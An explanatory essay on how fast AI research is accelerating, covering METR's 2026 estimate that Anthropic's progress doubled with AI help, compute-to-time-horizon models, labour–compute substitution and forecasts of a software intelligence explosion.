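If AI systems do part of the research, research effort can grow much faster than the number of researchers. METR studied this at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment for the work.

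METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

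METR guessed that AI help accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI help would add 0.8 times the old pace, and progress without it would be 1.2 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate of the pace therefore has some public support, but the 80 percent share depends largely on METR's judgment.

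The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a comment on the assessment, added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI accounted for most of the industry's acceleration in 2024, and Anthropic's scores did not start rising faster until late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have got the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later, which would explain its acceleration without any contribution from AI researchers.

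Epoch's public scores support the timing. Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, then about 22 points a year until June 2026. But Anthropic's earlier rate was already close to the 14 points a year that OpenAI achieved after its own acceleration, so it isn't clear that Anthropic had been missing the boost that OpenAI had.

A new, larger family of models could also look like an acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that METR's graph fits quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos to human research, without significant AI help. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a jump as the only explanation. METR also thinks that causes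 other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so its 80 percent figure applies to the later period.

More code doesn't speed up progress proportionally. In July 2026, METR (2026) considered how an eightfold increase in code output at Anthropic would affect research. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding, their total output would rise by the square root of 8, or about 2.8-fold, under a standard economic model. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. By METR's later estimates, the pace of progress with AI rose from 1.2 to 2.0 times its old level, an increase of about 1.7-fold. In the ideas equation, the 2.8-fold and 1.7-fold increases correspond to an l of about 0.5. A value below 1 makes sense because researchers also need compute for experiments, which AI help with coding doesn't supply.

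Whether this speed-up lasts depends on how quickly AI labour grows. In the ideas equation, a one-time increase in research effort speeds up progress only temporarily. AI differs from earlier inputs because better models can supply more research effort. Suppose effort E rises in proportion to A^v, where A is the level of technology. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to

A^(l × v − b)

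If l × v is greater than b, progress keeps speeding up. If the two are equal, progress is steady and faster than before, and if l × v is smaller, the speed-up fades. Public data give no reliable value for v or b in AI research. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

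## What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

If training compute grows more slowly, AI capability will probably improve more slowly too, but the size of the slowdown depends on where better methods come from. In a simple model of METR's time horizon by Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

### From compute to longer tasks

The model has two equations. In the first, the horizon H depends only on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. If a 1 percent rise in this product lengthens the horizon by p percent, then

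growth of H = p × (growth of C + growth of A)

The second is the ideas equation from the chip example, with experimental compute E as the research effort. Researchers use this computing power to try out ideas before the final training run. In the long run, the equation gives

growth of A = (l/b) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, so

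growth of H = p × (1 + l/b) × growth of compute

When compute grows more slowly, so do training runs. Researchers can also run fewer experiments, so they find better methods more slowly.

Whitfill and colleagues put p at about 0.45. They estimate that efficiency has grown about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval from 2-fold to 37-fold. Compute and the horizon have both grown three- to fourfold a year. If compute and efficiency each grow 3.5-fold a year, the first equation implies that the horizon doubles every seven months, which matches METR's record up to 2025. The table shows the doubling time when compute grows more slowly. The last column is calculated without the second equation, on the assumption that efficiency keeps growing at its old pace regardless of compute.

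| Yearly growth in compute | Horizon doubling time if efficiency follows compute | Horizon doubling time if efficiency keeps its old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold, as before | 7 months | 7 months |
| 1.9-fold (growth rate halved) | 15 months | 10 months |
| 1.53-fold (spending grows with the world economy) | 22 months | 11 months |
| None | longer and longer | 15 months |

### A test on two families of models

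Measuring p requires models that differ in compute but not in method. Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores. They fitted lines to the logarithms of horizon and compute, with the same slope for every combination of family and benchmark but a separate intercept for each.

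Across 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute, the shared slope explained about 91 percent of the variation that the separate starting levels left over (an R-squared of 0.906). But the largest models fell below the line. One likely reason is that Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text, so the largest had too little text for their size. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have produced an equally good model, the R-squared rose to 0.949.

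Some flattening remained, and a curve that allows for it fits slightly better, at 0.972. If returns to compute diminish, each doubling of the horizon needs more compute than the last. With this curve, the forecast delay in reaching week-long tasks after a compute slowdown is seven years instead of two.

### Month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that compute growth will slow because investors will want to see returns before they commit hundreds of billions of dollars, and because larger projects take longer to go from planning to completion. Whitfill and colleagues based their compute projection on OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In this projection, compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that growth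 after 2030 stays at its 2029–2030 rate and that computing power per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025.

If compute growth slows, AI agents reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. The delay grows to seven years at an 80 percent success rate, because more of the progress towards that harder milestone happens after the slowdown. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong post that also assumes slower scaling, expects models to pass the 50 percent milestone by 2030–2032 but not the 80 percent one. Its forecast includes a one-year head start from reinforcement learning.

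The assumed spending looks reasonable so far. OpenAI's spending on computing power was on course to roughly triple in 2026, and better chips provide more computing power per dollar. But that spending includes the cost of serving customers, which Whitfill and colleagues leave out. Revenue, which helps pay for compute, has also grown faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an eightfold yearly rate in the first part of 2026. None of this tests the important part of the forecast, the slowdown after 2028.

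The assumed horizons already look too short. METR's estimate for February 2026 was about twice what the old trend implied, although the margin of error was wide. If models are one doubling ahead, each later milestone arrives one doubling time earlier, which is seven months at the old pace but 15 months if compute growth has halved by then.

### Compute or the calendar

The historical record can't show that compute caused the growth in horizons. Both grew at steady rates, so the date predicts horizons as well as compute does. Wright's law has the same problem when production grows steadily. The Llama and Qwen test compares models built with the same methods, so it is evidence about p but not about what makes methods improve. Better methods account for about half of the growth in horizons in this model, and the claim that experimental compute drives those improvements is still an assumption.

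The acceleration in 2024 is also hard to reconcile with a constant ratio between the growth rates of time horizons and compute. According to *METR Time Horizons*, another LessWrong post, horizons began to grow about tenfold a year, doubling every three and a half months. At the old ratio, compute would have had to grow about as fast, but it didn't. The post concludes that capability depends less on compute than people believed, because companies can discover methods, such as large-scale reinforcement learning, that need only a fraction of total training compute.

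That conclusion may be too strong. If the acceleration came from rapid growth in reinforcement learning, the old ratio could return once that growth slows, and the post's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. But the later speed-up that METR found at Anthropic also came without faster growth in training compute. So the ratio can change a lot over a year or two, even if it is stable over a decade.

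### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

Whitfill and colleagues' main model leaves out research labour because they assume that compute is the main constraint on research. In an extension, research effort depends on both, and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year when compute growth slows. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45 percent, compared with 50 percent in the main model. If companies also hire more slowly when they buy fewer chips, the figure returns to 50 percent.

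The extension gives labour a weight of 0.67 in research effort, apparently by mistake. It cites Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which derived that figure as the weight of compute. The mix-up makes little difference to the result. With compute growing 3.5-fold a year, the slowdown is about 42 percent with one assignment and 47 percent with the other.

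Human staff numbers matter little here because they grow slowly, but AI systems that do research could multiply much faster. Whether this extra labour helps when the number of chips is fixed depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input replaces another. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, progress hits a ceiling however many researchers there are.

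Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and compute look like good substitutes. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and those experiments became more expensive as models grew. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

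The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and they warn that it could badly distort the second estimate. The ratio is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024, nine times as much as the final training runs.

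Those who expect compute to be a hard limit often borrow an elasticity from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out what this implies. If σ is the elasticity and the two inputs have equal weight, unlimited labour with fixed compute can speed up research by at most

2^(σ/(1−σ))

An elasticity of 0.7, estimated for American manufacturing, gives a limit of about fivefold. Forethought, a research organisation, considers any limit below tenfold implausible, because unlimited excellent researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the software. It also points out that more efficient algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, which made near-frontier experiments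 scarcer, yet algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have slowed. Forethought therefore prefers an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, which puts the limit at 32-fold or higher.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the note also questions the formula's assumption that compute and research labour are in balance today. That would be quite a coincidence, because compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012 and research labour by only three or four. If labour is now the scarcer input, adding AI researchers could help much more than the formula predicts.

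I find the argument about near-frontier experiments the most persuasive reply, since it rests on evidence from AI rather than factories. But it doesn't show that labour alone would be enough, because total experimental compute grew very fast throughout that decade.

### Gains that depend on scale

Better methods may also depend on compute in a way that research labour cannot replace. The first equation of Whitfill and colleagues assumes that an improvement raises efficiency by the same factor in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years, and could account for less than a tenfold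 gain.

Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at larger scale. In experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, improved faster with more compute than the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the total gain from all innovations is 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

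On this account, efficiency rose each year largely because companies used a few good ideas in ever larger training runs. If the runs stopped growing, this part of the gain would stop at once, even if researchers kept working. Measured progress also depends on the baseline. In one example, the efficiency of newer Transformers grows 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

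However, this comparison with the LSTM has little bearing on the horizon forecast, because METR's record starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. And p comes from scaling up Transformers, so p already includes their advantage at scale. The 3.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency must come mostly from other sources. The better balance between model size and data contributes a factor of 3.7 in total, barely more than one year's gain.

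In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho finds the evidence for scale dependence suggestive but shaky. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, but the essay compares extrapolations up to about 10^23. The experiments also leave out most gains from better data and post-training. Ho thinks data explain much of recent progress, because capability improved in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute.

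*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) also found that improvements in training text contributed more than improvements in model design. It compared model designs from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2, and training text from a 2019 collection of web pages linked from Reddit to a much larger 2025 set filtered by a trained classifier. Patel and Han nevertheless call it naive to conclude that work on models hardly mattered. If companies can keep improving their data without larger training runs, a compute slowdown would slow AI progress less. But making synthetic data and filtering text also take computing power, and better data might help large models more than small ones.

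If compute stopped growing, developers might also search more for methods that suit smaller runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up.

### When AI does the research

Progress could even speed up on a fixed number of chips if better AI systems make research productive enough. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms raise capability, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Progress keeps accelerating without more compute or people if the product of the three responses (how strongly each step affects the next) is greater than 1.

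Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency rises in proportion to research effort, because both seem to have tripled each year. They estimate that a 1 percent improvement in efficiency adds 0.065 points to Epoch's capability index. On these figures, the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15 percent. Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold boost from a model family that had gained about 16 points since early 2025, which works out at 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, so they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though they think it is getting stronger.

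This conclusion is sensitive to the first response. Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50. With the same growth in research effort, a tenfold gain would lower the threshold from 15 percent to about 7 percent, below the reported 9 percent. But if larger training runs produced half of the measured efficiency gain, research would account for only the other half, and the threshold would rise from 15 percent to about 31 percent.

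AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The returns from using AI systems for research may also diminish quickly. In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 percent.

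*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a newer model in which AI also speeds up research, covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, and AI becomes ten times as productive at research over this period. If compute doubles every six months, the period lasts 18 months. With Gan's other parameters unchanged, it would last 22 months if compute doubled every year and 32 months if compute stopped growing. Gan presents these parameters as a scenario, not as estimates, but they show that compute growth has a much weaker effect once AI does a large part of the research.

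### What each forecast assumes

Forecasts of progress on fixed hardware differ widely. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective compute would rise 100,000-fold within a year, and Ho guesses about 15 percent for a similar gain. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give about a 60 percent chance to a milder outcome, in which software alone produces more than three years of AI progress in less than one year. The table lists the assumptions that matter most.

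| Forecast | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues: month-long tasks delayed by four years | Experimental compute drives better methods; the horizon keeps responding to compute as before; AI does not take over research; OpenAI's 2025 spending forecast holds |
| Forethought: 10–40% chance of a software explosion | AI can do all the research; extra labour largely makes up for fixed compute |
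| Davidson and Houlden: three years of progress in one | AI fully automates research; software is still far from its limits |
| Cunningham and colleagues: no self-sustaining acceleration yet | Past returns to research continue; efficiency gains don't depend on scale; self-reported productivity is not too low |
| Gan: fast progress even if compute stops growing | AI has already automated engineering; its research productivity rises tenfold |

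Experiments could settle whether some of these assumptions hold. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper first step of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. But testing whether a discovery still works at the largest scale takes a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford.
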